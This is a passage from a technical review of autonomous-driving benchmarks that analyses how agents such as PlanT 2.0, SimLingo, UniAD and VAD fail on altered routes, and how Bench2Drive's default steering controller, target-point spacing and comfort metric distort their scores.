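Closed-loop tests confirmed the result of the cone test. With the cones removed and only the large warning sign left, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ depended on the sign, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. SimLingo, which has no LiDAR, fell only from 76 to 56, so Gerstenecker and colleagues suspect that TransFuser++ had learned the LiDAR pattern of the standard roadworks. Unfamiliar objects in the lane were harder still. No agent scored above 23 on them, although they were large and clearly visible in both the camera image and the LiDAR data.

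These results give some of the missing evidence on whether cues transfer between agents. Agents with cameras also react to a familiar part of the roadworks, but it may not be the part PlanT 2.0 reacts to, so a cue found in PlanT 2.0 does not predict which cue another agent uses.

HiP-AD and TransFuser++, which both predict boxes around other vehicles, showed a related bias in perception. When a car was parked at an odd angle, they often predicted a box at the usual parking angle. TransFuser++ sometimes got past the car anyway.

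The agents braked much more reliably for unfamiliar causes. They reacted well to deer and zebras, whose long legs may resemble a person's, but often missed pigs and crocodiles. In the standard scripts, only emergency vehicles take the agent's right of way, and SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car did so. Stickers and snow on stop signs raised SimLingo's stop-sign violations from 6% to 33% of scenarios, mainly because it stopped too far from the line.

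In the robustness group, PlanT 2.0 again swerved for roadworks that were not in its way. It also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone usually does. SimLingo slowed down and prepared to change lanes, but in most cases drove on.

Scores fell most where agents had to do something that the recordings almost never show. When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score and TransFuser++ lost 26.7%. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle in its path but planned to drive on at full speed. All four agents' scores fell from about 100 to 0 when a wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road, stood across the road. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7 when pedestrians were walking ahead, and it hit them in 87% of the runs. SimLingo can also describe its driving in words, and in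 these scenes it often described following a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

Some features of the benchmark exaggerate the largest drops. The harmonic mean is 0 whenever no route succeeds, whatever the DS. The 100 pairs cover 17 scenario types, so each type has only about six pairs, and a single variant, such as roadworks without cones, may have only one or two. Routes with a blocked road or a wall are paired with a standard route on an empty road, so the drop there reflects both an unfamiliar situation and a harder task. The roadworks and parked-car pairs are better evidence of reliance on familiar cues, because both routes contain an obstacle.

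### When the object is new but the gap is measured

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) built on Fail2Drive but varied one measured quantity at a time, such as the width of the gap between two parked cars. They ran three traffic seeds per setting.

In one test, fourteen different objects each stuck out 0.5 m into the lane, leaving about 8 m of road free. All the tested agents passed twelve of them, including a playground slide and a trampoline, without contact every time. An unusual appearance alone therefore doesn't seem to disrupt their driving. But with so much room, an agent that ignored the object completely might also have passed.

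In another test, a vending machine stuck out 0.49 to 0.68 m into the lane, leaving a gap of at least 2.32 m for a car 1.84 m wide. The rule-based expert PDM-Lite hit it in all 36 runs, and so did TransFuser v6 and BridgeDrive, which learned from this expert. HiP-AD, which was trained on other recordings, passed cleanly in 20 of 36 runs. Agents may therefore copy the expert's mistakes. TransFuser++ is an exception, since it also imitates PDM-Lite but stopped in 25 runs and passed cleanly in 8.

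TransFuser v6 showed the opposite fault when Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine between two waste bins beside an open road. It failed to drive on in 20 of 36 runs, including some with nothing in its lane, yet it passed in every run where the objects reached furthest into the lane. They take this as a sign that it reacts more to the cluttered scene than to the space left to drive through.

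The scoring formula can reward an agent for not recognising a blocked road. When the gap between the two parked cars was too narrow, SimLingo hit them without stopping in all 12 runs, yet averaged a DS of 52.2. The agents that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6, because stopping kept them from completing the route. BridgeDrive also drove into the cars every time but scored only 36.1, so failing to stop does not always lead to a higher score.

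### Training on the agent's own mistakes

*PlanT 2.0* recommends more varied training data as a remedy, with new kinds of obstacles, larger safety margins and an expert that does not always do the same thing. The researchers did not train on such data, so it is still unclear how much this would help.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports partial success from continuing to train an agent on situations it drove itself into, including the moments before the expert would have had to take over. On Fail2Drive's altered routes, the resulting agent beat SimLingo by about 3 points in DS and 11 points in success rate, while the two were about equal on the standard routes. It also slowed down and stopped at fully blocked roads, where SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed. The standard CARLA scenarios contain no fully blocked roads, and the paper suggests that the agent had learned a more general habit of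 stopping when its path is blocked. TransFuser++ still had a higher DS on both sets of routes.

Newer agents score much higher on Fail2Drive. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) gives BridgeDrive alone a harmonic mean of 93.3 on the standard routes and 78.3 on the altered ones, compared with 80.9 and 62.2 for SimLingo. BridgeDrive's score still drops by 16% on the altered routes, about the average for the seven agents in the original test. Combining BridgeDrive with the paper's system raises the two scores to 95.1 and 91.4, which cuts the drop to about 4%.

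## Scores earned by route following alone on Bench2Drive

On Bench2Drive, the benchmark's own software can do some of the steering instead of the agent under test. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured how much this matters for UniAD and VAD, two widely cited agents. Each is a single network that builds a bird's-eye view of the scene, detects and forecasts the traffic, and outputs waypoints. A car with no sensors that simply steered toward the route's target points scored almost as high as either agent.

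### The controller's two steering angles

Bench2Drive supplies a default controller for agents that output waypoints. At every step it computes several candidate steering angles, two of which matter here:

- The waypoint angle is the direction to a spot about 4 m along the agent's planned path.
- The target angle is the direction to the target point on the route.

The controller steers by the agent's waypoint angle unless the target angle is smaller or the tracking error (the gap between the car's course and the one it should follow) is large, in which case it uses the target angle instead. Its designers wanted to reduce jitter on straight roads and help with sudden turn commands. But Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that in some scenarios the controller replaced the agent's steering in more than half of frames.

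If the target point is 65 m ahead and 1 m to the side, the target angle is 0.9 degrees. A planned path that is 7 cm to the side after 4 m gives a larger waypoint angle, so the controller switches to the target point.

Now suppose a broken-down car blocks the lane 8 m ahead and the agent plans a swerve to the left. The spot 4 m along its path lies 20 degrees to the left. The target point lies 20 m ahead, beyond the obstacle, and about 1 m to the left because the road bends slightly. The target angle is

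$$\arctan(1.05/20) \approx 3^\circ$$

The controller uses the smaller of the two angles, so it steers left by the target angle of 3 degrees instead of the waypoint angle of 20 degrees. If the car followed each direction exactly, after 8 m it would be 2.9 m further left at 20 degrees but only 0.4 m further left at 3 degrees. Two cars that are each 2 m wide need 2 m between their centre lines to pass, so the car hits the obstacle. Planning a sharper swerve doesn't help, because the controller would still use the smaller target angle.

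The same rule can correct a bad plan. If the agent's waypoints lead 8 degrees to the right, towards the kerb, and the target point is 2 degrees to the left, the controller steers back to the lane. The default controller can therefore hide compounding errors, because the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its mistake.

### A car with no sensors

To measure the effect, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched the override off and tested both agents on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes that researchers commonly use during development. They also ran a constant-velocity baseline that ignores all sensor input, drives at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and steers toward the target point. In effect, this baseline is a hand-coded version of the learned target-point shortcut.

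The last change in the table below replaces the benchmark's target points with points spaced as they were in the agents' training data. The researchers made this change only with the override already off.

| Agent | Steering override | Target points | Driving Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Makes no difference | Default | 48.57 | 20% |
| UniAD | On | Default | 53.42 | 30% |
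| UniAD | Off | Default | 19.76 | 0% |
| UniAD | Off | As in training | 26.06 | 10% |
| VAD | On | Default | 52.37 | 30% |
| VAD | Off | Default | 52.49 | 30% |
| VAD | Off | As in training | 59.32 | 30% |

With the default settings, the baseline scores less than five points below both agents. It succeeded on two of the ten routes. If those two earned the full 100 points, the other eight averaged about 36, the score for finishing a route after hitting two vehicles (0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36). A car that never stops for anything can still get about half the possible Driving Score because the routes are short and a collision does not end the drive.

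UniAD lost 34 points when it steered for itself, and scored less than half as much as the car with no sensors. Most of its score on these routes therefore depended on the controller. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that UniAD perceives and forecasts the scene well but that its planning stage makes little use of this information, which may explain the drop.

VAD's score barely moved, perhaps because its own steering mostly agreed with the target angle, or because the override prevented about as many mistakes as it caused, since it corrects drift but weakens swerves. The average score can't distinguish these explanations. Still, the override affects agents very unequally, so the default scores of UniAD and VAD are not a fair comparison of how well they drive.

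The override affects only agents that send their waypoints to the default controller. Of the eight systems that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues evaluated, only UniAD and VAD do this. TransFuser v6, SimLingo, Orion and SparseDriveV2 use other controllers or produce other outputs.

### Target points at the wrong distance

The second problem is in the route information. In the training recordings, the target point was always just ahead of the car, at a median distance of 4.94 m and between 4.06 and 6.60 m in 90% of frames. It also moved smoothly, shifting by more than 1.5 m between frames less than 4% of the time.

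During evaluation, Bench2Drive thins out the route and picks the next remaining point more than 4 m away as the target point. Few points remain, so the target is usually much further away and jumps by tens of metres whenever the car reaches it. The median distance to the target was 64.6 m for UniAD and 16.6 m for VAD. In 13.7% of UniAD's frames, the target was behind the car.

Both agents used the same route planner, so the difference between them probably comes from how they drove. For example, a car that stops 65 m before its next target is logged at that distance in every frame until the run ends, and a car that has left its route may have the target behind it.

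The distance to the target point matters even if an agent never uses the point, because the navigation command it receives is the one attached to that point. UniAD and VAD are among the agents that take a command. At 5 m/s, a car reaches a point 4.94 m away in one second and a point 64.6 m away in 13 seconds. An agent that learned to turn right about a second after "turn right" appears may now get the command long before the junction.

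Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe a worse case. The car receives the command "turn right" too early and starts to turn. At the junction the command changes to "straight", although the car's heading and the road now both fit a right turn. The training data doesn't include this combination, and a compromise between the two manoeuvres can be dangerous.

Their replacement keeps all the route points, about 1 m apart, and follows them with a marker that only moves forward. At each step the marker skips points that are behind the car or closer than 4.06 m and stops at the next one. They set this threshold to the 5th percentile of the distances in the training data and did not tune it on the Driving Score.

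This reduced the median distance to 6.28 m for UniAD and 6.09 m for VAD. UniAD's score rose by 6.3 points and VAD's by 6.8. With the override off, the target point no longer steers the car, so the gains probably come from commands that arrive at the right time.

The repair is incomplete for VAD, where the share of frames with the target behind the car rose from 0.6% to 12.7%. In those frames, the car had left its intended path and the route ran back behind it. The earlier and later distances also depend on how each car drove, not only on the spacing of the points.

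### From ten routes to 220

On a ten-route test, each route is worth 10 points of success rate. One collision with a vehicle on an otherwise perfect route lowers that route's driving score by 40 points and the average by 4. VAD's gain from the respaced target points is thus equivalent to avoiding about two such collisions. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues give no error bars and mention no repeated runs, so this gain could easily be chance, as could UniAD's five-point lead over the car without sensors.

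UniAD's 34-point drop in average score is harder to dismiss. A route can lose at most 100 points, so UniAD must have scored lower on at least four of the ten routes.

Results on the full set of 220 routes are more reliable but less dramatic. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark and published scores for both agents, which the benchmark's public leaderboard still listed in June 2026. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran the released versions of the agents on the same routes with both corrections.

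| Agent | Published score, 220 routes | Corrected score, 220 routes | Default score, Dev10 | Corrected score, Dev10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.81 | 37.58 | 53.42 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 42.35 | 46.18 | 52.37 | 59.32 |

With the corrections, UniAD goes from 3.5 points ahead of the other agent to 8.6 points behind. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues suggest that UniAD's standing on the benchmark is largely an artifact of the test software. Its 51% loss on Dev10 fits that description, but on the 220 routes it lost only 18% of its published score.

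Even the 18% is uncertain, because the published and corrected scores come from different groups' runs, and *Comfortably Stuck* contains no new run of the default protocol on all 220 routes. The leaderboard also lists a smaller version of UniAD at 40.73. If the corrected score belongs to that version, the loss is only about 3 points. VAD's rise of 3.8 points could also be variation between runs.

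The constant-velocity car has no published score on the full 220 routes, so its 48.57 on Dev10 can't be compared directly with the 45.81 and 42.35 above. Both agents scored 8 to 10 points higher on Dev10 than on all 220 routes under the default protocol, so the constant-velocity car might also score lower on the full set.

### Why AD-MLP fails on the same benchmark

Before *Comfortably Stuck*, the best-known agent without sensors was AD-MLP, a small planning network. Löwens and colleagues list its inputs as the car's current motion and past trajectory, plus a navigation command. On nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, AD-MLP's predicted trajectories were about as accurate as those of agents with cameras. Most of those recordings show simple driving, where a planner that extends the current motion rarely makes large errors in open-loop testing.

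Jia and colleagues tested whether AD-MLP would do equally well when it had to drive. It scored 18.05 and succeeded on none of the 220 routes. They report that it quickly failed and got stuck, and note that straight driving is less dominant in Bench2Drive's data than in nuScenes.

AD-MLP also does badly on *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark that recreates real traffic in a simulator. It had a Driving Score of 29.01 and a success rate of 1%. Its average position error in open loop was also high, at 8.36 m, compared with 0.89 m for VAD and 1.08 m for UniAD. The recordings in *DriveE2E* cover a wider range of manoeuvres than those in nuScenes, so continuing the current motion no longer predicts them well.

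One agent without sensors scored 18 on Bench2Drive, and another scored nearly 49 on a subset of it. The results are compatible because the agents lack different things.

The constant-velocity car can't get stuck through its own decisions, because its speed is fixed at 5 m/s. AD-MLP has to choose its speed. Löwens and colleagues note that every Bench2Drive scenario starts with the car at a standstill. AD-MLP's input is then a speed of zero and a series of identical past positions. In the recordings, this input mostly occurs while the expert is waiting, which makes AD-MLP an obvious candidate for the inertia problem. The steering override can't get the car moving, because it doesn't change the planned speed.

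The constant-velocity car also receives target points that show where the road goes, while AD-MLP receives only a command. Jia and colleagues do not state which controller turned AD-MLP's plans into steering. If it was the default controller, AD-MLP had the same help with steering as UniAD, and its speed would be the most likely cause of its failure. If it was another controller, AD-MLP had to steer through bends and junctions based on its own past motion, and it would have left the road on many routes even if it had kept moving.

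Löwens and colleagues tested a planner that received only the car's speed and the command, without cameras or stored features. It scored 11.6 and had a success rate of 2.4%.

Fixing AD-MLP's speed at 5 m/s would show how much of its failure comes from standing still. Without that experiment, the results support two limited conclusions. First, an agent can't do well on Bench2Drive by continuing its own past motion, as Jia and colleagues argued. Second, a Driving Score around 50 on Dev10 is no evidence that an agent perceives anything, because driving steadily along points from the map earns about as much. UniAD and VAD each succeeded on only one more route than the baseline, so the success rate doesn't separate them from it any better.

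### Comfort scores for standing still

Bench2Drive also reports a comfort score, which has its own problem when cars don't move. The benchmark divides each drive into one-second segments of 20 frames. According to *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a segment counts as comfortable only if every sample in it stays within strict bounds on acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and yaw motion (turning).

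A stationary car meets all these bounds, and each further second of standing still adds another comfortable segment. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found coding errors that make moving cars look rougher than they are:

- The code assumes 10 measurements per second, while CARLA records 20. This doubles the computed jerk.
- It compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes them about 57 times too large.
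- It uses the turning rate where it should use the change in that rate.

Across eight systems, the comfort score correlated strongly with the share of time spent stationary (r = 0.97). VAD and UniAD stood still for 48% and 46% of the time and had the two highest comfort scores, 46.0 and 39.3. SparseDriveV2 stood still for only 7% of the time and had the lowest, 7.8, although its Driving Score was about twice theirs. In tests by Löwens and colleagues, a planner with a Driving Score of only 11.6 had a comfort score of 86.9, presumably because it hardly moved.

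Correcting only the code lowered the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 equal sections by distance rather than by time, so that a car gets no credit for standing still, and the correlation fell to 0.06. VAD dropped from first to fifth of the eight systems, but UniAD stayed near the top, so an agent that often gets stuck can still drive smoothly while it is moving.

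Under the old score, comfort and Driving Score were strongly negatively correlated (r = −0.73), which also made it seem that agents have to drive roughly to score well. With the new score, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found no such relationship among systems that drive at similar speeds, though eight systems are too few to rule out a weak one.

### 150 metres against two kilometres

Bench2Drive's short routes let Jia and colleagues test each scenario separately, but they also limit how far an agent has to drive without help. Nguyen and colleagues report that HiP-AD, an agent with six cameras, had a Driving Score of 86.8 on Bench2Drive and 7 on Longest6 v2. The steering override can't explain its high Bench2Drive score, because *MAPLE* (2026) lists HiP-AD among the agents that use SimLingo's controller instead of the default one.

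Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, since penalties multiply over a longer drive. Suppose an agent finishes its 150 m routes and loses points only through infractions. A score of 86.8 then corresponds to an average penalty factor per kilometre of

$$0.868^{1/0.15} \approx 0.39$$

HiP-AD's route completion on Longest6 v2 was 56%, or 1.12 km of a route about 2 km long. If it committed infractions at the same rate, its score there would be about 56 × 0.39^1.12, or 19. The table shows the same estimate for three other agents that Nguyen and colleagues compared.

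| Agent | Bench2Drive score | Longest6 v2 Route Completion | Longest6 v2 score, estimated | Longest6 v2 score, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 56 | 19 | 7 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 70 | 16 | 22 |
| TransFuser++ | 83.5 | 70 | 13 | 23 |
| TransFuser v6 | 95.2 | 91 | 50 | 62 |

The estimate is crude, because the two benchmarks have different traffic and scenarios, and the formula does not hold exactly for scores averaged over routes. But the other three agents scored higher on the long routes than it predicts, while HiP-AD got less than half its predicted score. Route length explains most of HiP-AD's fall, but not why it fell so much further than agents with about the same score on Bench2Drive.

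HiP-AD's training data is a likely reason for its score of 7. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it trained on a dataset optimised for Bench2Drive, while the other three agents in the table learned from PDM-Lite or its successor LEAD. The expert an agent imitates also matters, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that many earlier agents on Bench2Drive imitated Think2Drive, a weaker expert than PDM-Lite. The score is therefore weak evidence of what HiP-AD's network could do if trained on recordings of long drives in dense traffic.

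The route signal could also contribute, because in *MAPLE*'s comparison HiP-AD receives commands, while SimLingo receives target points. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents with commands completed only about half of each 1.5 km route, which is close to HiP-AD's 56%. This weakness would hardly lower scores on Bench2Drive, because its routes are too short for many deviations.

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning* describes Bench2Drive, which uses short routes, as closer to a "training" benchmark because agents see the test environments during training.

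An agent can also make errors on these routes and still get a high Driving Score. TransFuser v6 has a Driving Score of 95.2 against its expert's 96.8, but its success rate is 86.8% against 96.6%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to infractions near the end of a route, which lower the score only slightly because the agent has already covered most of the distance. That is true of errors that end the drive, such as leaving the route, but a collision multiplies the score by the same factor wherever it happens. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from routes that the agent finished with a single penalty, which the success rate counts as failures.
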